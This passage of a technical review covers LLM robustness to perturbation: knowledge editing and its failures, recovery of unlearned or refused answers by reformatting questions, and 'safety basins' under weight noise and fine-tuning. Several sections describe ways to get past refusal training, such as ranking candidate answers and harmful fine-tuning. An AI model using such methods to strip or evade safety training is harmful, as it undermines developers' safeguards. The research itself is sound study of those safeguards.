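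Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the response depends on the direction of the disturbance. In Gemma 2 9B, they took the stream's vector after an early layer and turned it towards a chosen direction without changing its length:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d

Here a is the original vector, d is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it, and α is the angle of the turn. They then let the model continue and measured how far the vector at the second-to-last layer had moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which this distance crossed half the largest response to the less sensitive of the two directions being compared. The response is already substantial at this angle, which lies some way past the end of the flat part.

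Their main question was whether the model responds more to features than to mixtures of features. One of their candidate features was the difference between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", averaged over many pairs. They measured the plateau-breaking angles for two such directions, α₁ and α₂, and then for mixtures of the two. A mixture that makes an angle φ with the first direction breaks the plateau at an angle α given by

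(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

The exponent p describes the shape of the plateau's edge, not the plateau's width. A higher p means the model is less sensitive to mixtures relative to the pure directions. Suppose both pure directions break the plateau at the same angle. If p = 2, an even mixture breaks it at that angle too. In general, the sine of the mixture's angle must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the sine of the pure directions' angle. This factor is about 1.05 when p = 2.3 and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

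| Direction | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.02 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. The candidate features in the first three rows all average above 2, while the controls are close to 2. The differences between randomly paired texts are the strictest control, because they are computed in much the same way as the matched differences but don't isolate a concept. The result for matched prompts held in five other models. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually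 rotated those directions towards random ones, p fell to about 2.

An exponent p above 2 matters because of superposition. A network that computes with overlapping features needs to suppress the interference between them without suppressing the features. With p = 2, the model can't be more sensitive to every feature than to their mixtures. If its sensitivities to two features are 4 and 1, an even mixture has a sensitivity of 2.5, so the model responds more to the mixture than to the weaker feature. If the two sensitivities are equal, every mixture has the same sensitivity as the features. The problem is worse when there are more features than dimensions, because a response with p = 2 can have no more independent preferred directions than the stream has dimensions. With p = 4 and two features of sensitivity 1, an even mixture's sensitivity falls to 0.5.

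The measured preference is small, since the factor of 1.05 means an even mixture needs only about 5% more disturbance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent may be higher, because their candidate directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. That network was very different from a language model, so its exact values are a weak guide.

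The plateaus could also have other explanations. Training may have made the model generally robust to small changes, without any mechanism for correcting interference. Alternatively, normal activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may pull small deviations back towards it. A high p is also not enough to identify a feature, because a search for directions that maximised p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

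These results suggest that a network damps a small change more easily along a generic direction than along a feature. Plateaus are also more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement, so edits to early layers may be damped more than edits to late layers. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed activations, not weights, so plateaus for weight changes have to be measured separately. ROME largely avoids damping on its target prompt because it searches for a value that changes the final answer.

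Varying the edit's strength can help distinguish damping from backup computation. If later components compensate in proportion to the lost signal, as Ahmad and colleagues found, doubling a modest edit should roughly double its effect on the output. On a plateau, where later layers damp small changes, a small edit has almost no effect and a larger one has a disproportionate effect. Freezing the later layers is less useful, because it would stop both compensation and damping. Before testing either explanation, researchers need to confirm that the stored weights changed, since rounding can erase a small update.

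### Other routes to the old answer

An edit can also miss the route a model uses to answer a different question, so the model still gives the old answer. The clearest tests require the model to use an edited fact to answer another question. *MQuAKE* (2023), a set of such tests, builds its questions from chains of facts. Suppose a model has learned that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister and that Carrie Johnson is his wife. If an edit changes the prime minister to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change to Sunak's wife. Researchers call such consequences the ripple effects of an edit. A model fails this test if it names Sunak as prime minister but still gives Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife.

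The MQuAKE questions used in *PokeMQA* (2023) each depend on a chain of two to four facts. Some of the edits are invented, and others reflect real changes over time. *PokeMQA* also checks each intermediate answer, because a model can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning.

An edit's effect on a multi-step question may depend on which step needs the edited fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 questions that need it in the first step from 359 that need it in the second. ROME changes what an MLP block returns for the key produced by the subject's name. In the question about the prime minister's wife, the subject of the first step is the United Kingdom, and the word "British" at least points to it. But suppose the edit had instead changed the fact of who Boris Johnson's wife is. The question never names him,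 so the model first has to work out that he is the prime minister, perhaps after the calculation has passed the edited layer. The edit could then work for every question that names him and still have no effect on this one.

Old answers can also return when earlier text mentions them. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3 8B to give new answers, then put text about the old answer before the same prompts. The text was a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The last three columns show how often the model went back to the old answer:

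| Method | New answer without added text | After a Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These rates overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues selected cases in which the old answer could return. They still show that edits with a perfect score on the original prompt can fail often on a slightly longer one.

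To find out why, Xie and colleagues copied internal states from runs with the added text into runs without it. Copying early-layer states at the last token of the subject made the new answer less likely. Copying later-layer states at the end of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one. Some attention heads in the later layers seemed to add the old answer at that position. This fits the idea that an edit to an early MLP block can leave a later route to the old answer intact. However, the added text names the old answer, so some of these heads may have copied it from the text instead of retrieving it from the weights.

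### Answers that return when the format changes

Knowledge can also survive an attempt to remove it. An essay in ICLR Blogposts compares forgetting in a neural network to suppression rather than deletion, because knowledge can reach the output by several routes. Proud and Fram tested for this by asking for the same facts in different formats.

Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about geography, and to give a plausible but wrong place if someone removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, including "What is the capital of Canada?" Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the trained models whether each suggestion was the capital and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". When the true answer was among the suggestions, the trained models ranked it highest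 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

The models could evidently still distinguish most of the right answers from the wrong ones. But this doesn't mean the method gave an attacker much help. Over all 159 facts, including those for which the small model never suggested the right answer, the method found 83.7% of the answers, while taking the small model's most frequent suggestion found 85.2%. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the facts while designing the experiment.

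Training a model to refuse isn't necessarily meant to delete anything, so the results with RMU are more relevant to unlearning. Applying RMU at layer 27 of two Qwen models reduced accuracy to between 47% and 60% when the candidate answers were ranked by how likely the model was to write each one. Ranking the same candidates by the probability of "Yes" still picked the right answer for every fact tested, in all eight runs. This happened even though all 24 RMU settings tested, including these eight, did more collateral damage than the study's limit allowed.

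A test with questions about film directors gave a similar split. Proud and Fram trained models to refuse these questions, with a defence meant to mislead anyone trying to remove the refusal, and then removed it by editing the weights. The defended models then wrote the right director for at most 46% of the test films, while undefended models did so for 57% to 61%. The defended models still ranked the true director first among four candidates for 94% to 99% of films. This comparison is weaker because the writing and ranking tests used different films, and because Proud and Fram chose among their edits partly by how well the models could still rank the candidates.

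### Failed edits and narrow edits

An edit has failed on its target if the original question still gets the old answer. If that answer has changed but the new fact doesn't carry over to other wordings, longer chains or other formats, the change is real but narrow. A single average over all the questions can hide the difference. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* therefore scores the edited fact on a rephrased question, the other fact in the chain, and the full two-step question separately. If the original question already gets the new answer, the three scores suggest different problems:

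| Edited fact, rephrased | Other fact | Two-step question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The edit works only for certain wordings |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The edit damaged the other fact, or the model never knew it |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model isn't using the new fact in the chain |

The last row needs a comparison with the unedited model. A model may recall two facts separately and still fail to combine them, so the edit is a likely cause of a wrong answer only if the unedited model could answer the two-step question with the old fact. A wrong answer of "Carrie Johnson" would suggest that the old fact is still in use, whereas an unrelated name could mean that the edit disrupted the reasoning.

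Multiple-choice tests also need a baseline, because a model can do well by ruling out implausible options even if it doesn't know the fact. Comparing the edited model's score with the scores of the original model and a model that never learned the fact would show how much of the edited model's score comes from knowledge that survived the edit.

The choice of test also depends on what the edit is for. An edit meant to correct a fact has to produce the new answer wherever the fact matters, so a narrow edit may be of little use. If the edit is meant to stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge, a changed answer to the direct question is even weaker evidence that the edit worked, because anyone who can use the model can ask in another format.

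## Measuring the plateau with random weight noise

Someone planning an edit wants to know how much the weights can change before the behaviour changes. To measure this plateau, researchers usually add random noise to all the weights, increase it in steps, and score the model each time.

### The procedure

1. Choose a behaviour and a score for it, such as the share of 100 arithmetic questions the model answers correctly.
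2. Draw a random direction, d, by drawing one number for each weight from a normal distribution.
3. Rescale d to match the size of the weights, either layer by layer or for the whole network at once. Call the result d̂.
4. Step along the direction by giving the model the weights θ + αd̂, where θ is the original weights and α takes a series of positive and negative values.
5. Score the model at every step, on the same questions each time.
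6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new directions.
7. For each direction, record the plateau's width, meaning the largest α reached before the score changes by more than a chosen tolerance. Record also how far the score drops at the next step.

For step 3, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, scale each layer i separately:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

The bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares. With this scaling, α = 0.1 means that the noise in every layer is a tenth as long as the layer's weights. Another method scales the whole direction to the length of all the weights together. Suppose a network has two layers with equally many weights and lengths of 30 and 40, so its total length is 50. At α = 0.1, both methods add noise with a total length of 5. Scaling by layer gives the first layer noise of length 3 and the second layer noise of length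 4, which is 10% of each layer's length. Scaling by total length gives each layer noise of length about 3.5, which is about 12% of the first layer's length and 9% of the second's.

If the noise isn't scaled to the size of the weights, two networks that compute the same function can seem to differ in robustness. For example, a network with a weight of 1 before a ReLU and a weight of 1 after it gives the same outputs if those weights are changed to 10 and 0.1. But adding 0.05 to the second weight raises the output by 5% in the first version and by 50% in the second. If the noise is instead 5% of each weight, both outputs change by the same percentage.

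Plateau widths from different studies can therefore be compared only if they are in the same units. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on every weight corresponds to α = 0.5 in a matrix whose weights are typically around 0.02, but to α = 0.1 in one whose weights are typically around 0.1.

### How the tolerance sets the width

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and noise along one direction changes their scores as follows (the numbers are invented):

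| α | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 78 |
| 0.10 | 79 | 78 |
| 0.15 | 77 | 78 |
| 0.20 | 70 | 77 |
| 0.25 | 42 | 76 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 40 |

The width of each plateau depends on how many lost answers still count as "nearly constant":

| Tolerated loss | Width for A | Next drop for A | Width for B | Next drop for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer | 0.10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
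| 3 answers | 0.15 | 7 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 10 answers | 0.20 | 28 | 0.25 | 36 |

Model A looks more robust when the tolerance is one answer, but model B looks more robust when it is three or ten. A generous tolerance also makes both plateaus appear to end abruptly, because the plateau then includes the early decline.

The formal definition in *AsFT* (2025) makes this choice explicit for safety. It takes two random directions and defines the basin as the set of steps for which

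S(θ + αd̂₁ + βd̂₂) ≤ S_threshold

within set limits on α and β. S is a score that is lower for safer models. A different threshold gives a different basin for the same model.

Small test sets add to the uncertainty in the width. If a model refuses all 80 harmful requests in a test, its true rate of answering such requests could still be as high as 3.7% (at 95% confidence), so the test can miss a small rise. Averaging across directions can also mislead. If five directions break a behaviour abruptly at five different distances, the average score falls gradually in stages, even though the score along each direction falls abruptly. The procedure therefore records a width for each direction before averaging.

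### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues used the procedure to study refusal of harmful requests in four chat models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral (version 0.2) and Vicuna (version 1.5). They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of 80 harmful requests that a model answered without using any of a list of typical refusal phrases. They took 20 steps along each direction, with α between −0.5 and 0.5.

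All four models stayed about as safe as the originals for some distance around the original weights, then appeared to lose their safety in a single step. Peng and colleagues called the safe region the safety basin. They also found it when they replaced the phrase list with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and when they used a second set of requests covering 11 prohibited uses. But the steps along each direction were about 0.05 apart, so a gradual decline over that distance would also look sudden.

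The phrase list wrongly counts gibberish as a successful attack, because gibberish contains no refusals. Llama 2 was damaged badly enough to write gibberish at α = ±0.5. But its perplexity on ordinary prompts stayed low up to about α = ±0.4, so over much of the range it had stopped refusing while still writing fluently.

Their sample answers show how uneven the damage can be. At α = −0.25, Llama 2 correctly added up a start-up's spending to $12,000, but also began a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. At +0.25 along the same direction, it refused to help with viruses but responded that the question about the start-up was unclear. These are only two prompts, but they show why a single width for both signs of α can be misleading.

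To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation):

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α, β, …)], over points where S < S_max

The average runs over random points with each coordinate between −0.5 and 0.5. S_max is the worst possible score, which for the attack success rate is 100. If five sampled points had rates of 0, 0, 10, 60 and 100, the last would drop out and VISAGE would be the average of 100, 100, 90 and 40, or 82.5.

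The score hardly depends on the number of random directions averaged. For Llama 2, the average over three directions was already close to the average over eight, and Peng and colleagues used three from then on. Maps over two directions ranked the models in the same order as maps along a single direction, but took much more computation.

| Model | VISAGE, usual system prompt | VISAGE, no system prompt | Harmful requests answered without noise |
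|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.40 | 81.10 | 0.38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.32 | 80.68 | 0.19% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 1.15% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 2.5% |

The system prompt is the standing instruction that precedes a user's message. Llama 3 had none of its own, so it used Llama 2's. Removing the system prompts moved Vicuna's score from below Mistral's to above it, and lowered an older Mistral model's score from 74.11 to 20.78. So the basin depends on the system prompt as well as the weights. Vicuna's figure is also less certain, because a second table in the same paper gives 73.26 for what seems to be the same setting.

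VISAGE is a poor measure of the plateau's width because it leaves out the points where safety has failed completely. A model that refuses every request up to α = 0.1 and none beyond it would score 100, and so would a model that does the same up to α = 0.4. If the second model complied with 99% of requests beyond α = 0.4 instead of all of them, those points would count, and it would score lower than the first despite its wider plateau. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work.

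They also propose VISAGE as a forecast of how well safety survives further training. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna answered 89.2%, in line with their VISAGE scores. But the difference is small, both models had become thoroughly unsafe, and training doesn't move the weights in a random direction.

Whether a plateau appears also depends on the requests used to test the model. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 on six jailbreaks, prompts that earlier researchers had designed to get past its refusals. Four of them worked on the original model, but they worked less well on copies with slight noise added to the weights. The prompts had been fitted closely to the original weights, so it took less noise to disrupt the attacks than to disrupt the refusals. On this test, the unedited model is near a peak of unsafety, with no plateau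 around it.

### Whether capabilities have basins too

Peng and colleagues thought the basin shape was peculiar to safety. When they tested noisy copies of Llama 2 on three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, American history and American foreign policy), scores changed gradually, with no sudden edge. They describe a peak at the original weights followed by a slow decline, but abstract algebra also peaked at α = 0.2, and foreign policy scored slightly higher at 0.15 than at zero. The comparison covers only one model, one random direction and three subjects. A ruined model would also still score about 25% on MMLU by guessing, which leaves less room for scores to fall sharply.

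Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) later came to the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, finding basins for mathematics and coding as well as safety. A model performs almost identically to the original inside a basin, but the ability collapses outside it. They also describe a broader basin for basic language ability, which they attribute to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Fine-tuning then creates narrower basins for specific abilities inside the broad one.

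Some of this nesting is unavoidable, because a model that can't write a coherent sentence can't write a correct solution to a mathematics problem either. The informative result is that specific abilities fail at noise levels where language still works. Peng and colleagues found that Llama 2 likewise stopped refusing while it could still write coherently.

Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about half a billion weights, showed no basin under the scoring that revealed one in larger models. *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, the version of Chen and colleagues' work presented at ICLR 2026, puts more emphasis on the growth of basins with scale. Peng and colleagues had found a similar trend for safety: the basin was wider in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight one.

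Nobody can test every direction in a space of seven billion dimensions, so Chen and colleagues used a statistical test to estimate how many leave the safety score unchanged. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions do so at a noise scale of 0.01.

The logic of such a test is simple. If no more than 90% of directions were harmless, the chance that 44 random draws would all turn out harmless would be at most

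0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097

which is just under 1%. So 44 harmless draws in a row would be enough for this conclusion, and if a few draws did harm, the test would need more of them. The number of weights doesn't enter the calculation, which is why a modest number of draws can support a claim about such a large space. The claim still allows for up to one random direction in ten to be harmful, and it covers only the noise distribution used for the draws. Worst-case directions, which an attacker or a training run could find, might almost never come up in a random sample.

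The noise scale of 0.01 is more doubtful, because safety stays constant only up to 0.001 in Chen and colleagues' own table of raw scores. The paper also gives another noise scale as 0.003 in the main text but 0.03 in the appendix. At least one of these figures is probably a mistake, or the experiments used different units. The test therefore supports the claim that most small random changes are harmless better than it supports any particular width for the plateau.

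Of the things both studies measured, they agree only about safety. The evidence for basins in capabilities is broader than the evidence against them, since Peng and colleagues tried only one direction in one model. But the studies used different tests and different models, and Chen and colleagues found no basin in their smallest model, so the choice of model matters. Scoring refusals, written mathematics and multiple-choice answers on the same noisy copies of the same models would show whether the difference lies in the abilities or in the tests.

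### Smooth likelihoods and right-or-wrong scores

A serious objection is that all of these plateaus could be artifacts of scoring. A benchmark usually marks each answer right or wrong, so noise might steadily lower the probability of the right answer from the first step without changing the score until a wrong answer becomes more likely.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and always gives the more probable one. Let its margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, fall with noise as 4.5 − 100α². The probability of the right answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

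| α | Margin | Probability of right answer | Loss | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.989 | 0.01 | Right |
| 0.10 | 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.03 | Right |
| 0.15 | 2.25 | 0.905 | 0.10 | Right |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.47 | Right |
| 0.25 | −1.75 | 0.148 | 1.91 | Wrong |

The margin changes smoothly, while the mark stays flat and then drops. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast when they added noise. The loss on reference answers rose smoothly, but the benchmark scores stayed flat before falling.

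They reply that the loss can overstate the damage. It measures how probable one particular text is under the model, and a noisy model may word its answer differently. If the reference text is "The total is 12" and the noisy model has become more likely to write "Altogether there are 12", the loss goes up although the model can still do the sum. They illustrate this with one prompt and nine noisy copies of a model, whose answers changed in wording but stayed correct.

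The reply is partly right, because loss on a fixed text depends on more than ability. But one prompt isn't enough to tell how much of the rise in loss comes from rewording and how much from shrinking margins, and both probably contribute. A better test would use questions whose answers can't be reworded, such as multiple choice, and track the margin between the right option and the highest-scoring wrong one. Another would sample many answers to each question instead of taking the most probable one, so that the share of correct answers reflects the underlying probabilities.

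The objection also doesn't fully explain a basin. Right-or-wrong marking makes the score for each question change in a single step, but a whole benchmark drops suddenly only if most of its questions fail at about the same noise level. If their margins vary widely, the questions fail at different noise levels and the total score declines gradually, even with right-or-wrong marking. Qwen2.5-0.5B was marked the same way and showed no basin, possibly because its margins were too small or too varied.

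Image classifiers provide an example of gradual decline. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, studied weight noise because some low-power chips store weights as electrical conductances, which are never exact. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to sort pictures into 100 categories, both in the usual way and with random noise added to the weights during training. The noise levels are relative to the largest weights in each filter, so they don't correspond to Peng and colleagues' α:

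| Noise when tested | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.3% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| Training with noise of 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

Accuracy declines gradually as noise increases, even though each answer is scored only as right or wrong. At the 0.05 noise level, scores varied between noise draws with a standard deviation of only about two points. If the gradual decline came from averaging over directions that each fail suddenly, some noisy copies at that level would be nearly intact and others useless. Training with noise slowed the decline but lowered noise-free accuracy by about two points.

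The same reasoning suggests why refusals might fail more abruptly than knowledge of history as noise increases. Harmful requests in a test set resemble one another, and the model begins its replies to them with similar words, so their margins may reach zero at about the same noise level. History questions draw on many separate facts, some of which the model knows more firmly than others. Much of what Peng and colleagues saw would then be consistent with a smooth loss of margin, but neither study measured margins for individual questions.

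The plateau in behaviour is still real. If the model gives its most probable answer and that answer stays right, the user sees no difference. But this doesn't show that the internal calculation is unaffected. A model near the edge of its plateau may have the same score as the original but much less margin, so a second edit, an unusual wording or a little randomness in choosing words could change its answers.

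### Other measures of flatness

Several other measures describe how flat the surroundings of a trained model are, and most use the loss instead of a benchmark score. The simplest is sharpness, the rise in loss between the original weights w and a nearby point:

sharpness = L(w + p) − L(w)

Jacobson and colleagues distinguish two versions. In one, p is a random step, as in the noise procedure. In the other, p follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If p is random noise with a small standard deviation σ on each weight, the average sharpness is approximately

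½σ²(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

where cⱼ is the curvature of the loss along weight j. A few sharply curved directions among billions of flat ones therefore barely affect the random version, though they can dominate the version that follows the gradient.

Sharpness is calculated from the loss, so it reflects a shrinking margin long before any answer changes, but it also reflects harmless rewording. It describes only small steps, so it can't reveal an edge of the plateau further out. For example, the functions x² and x² + 1,000x⁶ have the same curvature at zero, and at x = 0.1 the second is only 10% larger. At x = 0.5, the first is 0.25 and the second is almost 16.

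Basin volume takes in all directions at once. It is the volume of the connected region of weight space around a model where the loss stays within a tolerance ε of its value at the centre. In principle it answers a question that no single width can, namely how much of the surrounding space preserves the behaviour. In practice it is very hard to estimate from random directions. If every straight line out of the centre leaves the region only once, then

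volume ∝ average over directions of (width)ⁿ

where n is the number of weights. Suppose n is only 100, and 99 directions in 100 have a width of 1 while the remaining one has a width of 1.1. Since 1.1¹⁰⁰ is about 13,800, the rare wider directions account for more than 99% of the volume. With billions of weights, far smaller differences would have the same effect. A handful of random directions can therefore give a good idea of the typical width and almost none of the volume.

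The local learning coefficient, written λ, describes how the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. For small ε, leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

If the loss is x² + y², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x² and y makes no difference, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights, and it is lower when some combinations of weights can change without affecting the loss. Curvature doesn't capture all of these differences. The losses x⁴ and x⁶ both have zero curvature at the minimum, but λ is ¼ for x⁴ and ⅙ for x⁶.

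Researchers have used the coefficient mainly to study training. In *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tracked it while a small language model learned, and used it to divide training into distinct stages. They connected these stages to changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

The coefficient is less useful for deciding how large an edit a model will tolerate, because it leaves out the constant c. The losses x² and 100x² both have λ = ½, but the range of x that keeps the loss within any given tolerance is ten times as wide for x² as for 100x².

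## Why the direction of a weight change matters as well as its size

Adding random noise to a network's weights shows how far they can move in a typical direction before a behaviour changes. Targeted edits and training steps don't move the weights in typical directions, so they can have many times the effect of random noise of the same size, or no effect at all.

### Random noise and chosen edits

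Suppose a weight matrix W, with n inputs and m outputs, receives an activation vector z. Adding a matrix E to W changes the output by Ez. Let r be the total length of E.

If E is random noise, its entries have a typical size of r/√(mn). Each output changes by a sum of n terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a typical change of r|z|/√(mn), where |z| is the length of z. Taking all m outputs together multiplies this by √m, so

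random noise: |Ez| ≈ r|z|/√n

Now let E be a rank-one edit, ruvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. It changes the output by r(v·z)u, which gives two extreme cases:

edit aligned with z: |Ez| = r|z|

edit at right angles to z: |Ez| = 0

When n is 4,096, the width of Llama 2 7B's residual stream, the aligned edit changes the output 64 times as much as the noise does. In a matrix with four inputs and one output, three edits of length 1 can also have different effects. If the input z is (1, 0, 0, 0), adding the noise (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to the weights changes the output by 0.5, adding the aligned edit (1, 0, 0, 0) changes it by 1, and adding the perpendicular edit (0, 1, 0, 0) does not change it.

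The gap is larger still if only one direction of the output matters, like the direction Astra reversed to stop Qwen3.5-0.8B's loops. Noise spreads its effect across all m output directions, so the effect along any one of them is typically r|z|/√(mn). The matrices in that edit have n = 3,584 inputs and m = 1,024 outputs, so a perfectly aligned edit would move the stream about 1,900 times as far along the chosen direction as noise of the same length.

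These figures describe one matrix and one input, and later layers may damp or amplify the change. Noise also disturbs every input about equally, while the aligned edit acts strongly only on inputs that resemble z. Even so, the width of a random plateau is a poor guide to how large a targeted edit has to be. Suppose a behaviour survives noise up to 10% of a matrix's length. If the matrix has 4,096 inputs, a rank-one edit of 0.16% of its length can change the output for a chosen input as much as the noise does at the edge of the plateau. A small edit can therefore work despite a wide plateau, though it may also fail because it responds to inputs that never occur or writes along a direction that later layers ignore.

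Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts and measured the distance between the two sets of weights. They then moved one network's weights the same distance in a random direction. As they made the networks wider, the damage from this move soon became negligible. The distance between the trained networks did not grow much with width, so a random change of that length was spread over more weights and had less effect, as the formula predicts.

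The second trained network was exactly as far from the first as the randomly moved copy was, but its hidden activations differed from the first network's in a qualitatively different way than the copy's did. Ito and colleagues conclude that random changes don't capture how trained networks are related to each other. They tested only fairly simple image classifiers, so the result supports the principle that direction matters but doesn't measure the effect in language models.

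### Worst-case and fine-tuning directions

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a version of the study that found basins for mathematics and coding. It compares random directions with two other kinds, all scaled to the same length so that only the direction differs.

Researchers searched for the worst-case direction by using gradient steps to raise the loss as much as possible. In three models of seven to eight billion weights, every ability they measured collapsed at the first distance tested along this direction. The plateau, the range over which performance stays steady, is narrower than the spacing between tests, so its exact width is unknown.

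Each fine-tuning direction was a straight line from Qwen2.5-7B's weights through those of a fine-tuned copy. The plateau towards Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a further-trained version from the same developers, looked much like the one for random noise. The plateau was narrower and its edge steeper towards a copy fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions that differs more from the original training data. Towards a copy fine-tuned on harmful examples, refusals failed quickly while other abilities held up.

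Fine-tuning directions therefore lie between random and worst-case ones, and where they lie depends on the data. However, each map comes from a single fine-tuned model, and the rescaling may extend the line well beyond the distance the fine-tuning covered.

Chen and colleagues also found that the basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7B model. The dilution that Ito and colleagues describe can't explain this, because the noise per weight stayed the same, so the total length of the noise grew with the model.

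They propose that benign fine-tuning in practice does no more damage than random noise, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model and noise isn't. To support this, they trained versions of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, adding noise to the weights of one version at every training step. That version had a wider basin and lost less of its earlier ability during later fine-tuning on Alpaca. The experiment suggests that a wider basin helps, but the proposed limit fits poorly with their map for Qwen, where moving the weights in the Alpaca direction did more damage than noise of the same length. The limit could still hold in practice if fine-tuning moves the weights a much shorter distance than the noise does.

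### A guarantee for noisy copies

Chen and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for every direction, including the worst. It applies to a smoothed model, meaning one that gets fresh random noise on its weights each time someone uses it. Let S̄(θ) be the average score of these noisy copies, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the noise on each weight has standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₁, then

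S̄(θ₁) ≥ S̄(θ₀) − |θ₁ − θ₀| / (√(2π)σ)

The noise has a standard deviation of σ in every direction, including the direction from θ₀ to θ₁. If the two points are much closer together than σ, the noisy copies of one are distributed almost identically to the noisy copies of the other, so their average scores can't differ much. This holds however the network works and whatever the fine-tuning was for.

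A tighter version uses Φ, the cumulative normal distribution:

S̄(θ₁) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(θ₀)) − |θ₁ − θ₀|/σ)

In their example, Qwen2.5-7B's noisy copies score at least 0.9 on safety when σ is 0.003. The two bounds then guarantee these scores:

| Distance moved by all weights together | First bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.0015 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

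These distances are tiny compared with the length of the noise. Noise of 0.003 on each of seven billion weights has a total length of about 250, but the guarantee has almost disappeared at a distance of 0.006. Changing a single weight by 0.01 falls outside the guarantee. The noise is long only because it has a small component in each of billions of directions. A bound that must also cover the worst direction can rely only on the noise's small component along that direction.

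If the 0.03 in the paper's appendix is the right value of σ, all the distances are ten times as long but still very short. The guarantee also does not bound the score of the fine-tuned model without noise, although Chen and colleagues report that a single noisy copy usually scores about the same as the average. They describe the bound as loose. It is mainly useful for showing that widening the basin helps, since doubling σ doubles the distance covered if the average score stays the same.

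### A basin that is wide in one direction

*AsFT* looks for a direction that fine-tuning can safely follow. It defines the alignment direction as the weights of a safety-trained chat model minus those of its base model. Llama 2 7B stayed safe when its weights moved a long way in this direction, but a much smaller move in the direction found by training on harmful examples made it unsafe. The paper calls this pattern a narrow safety basin.

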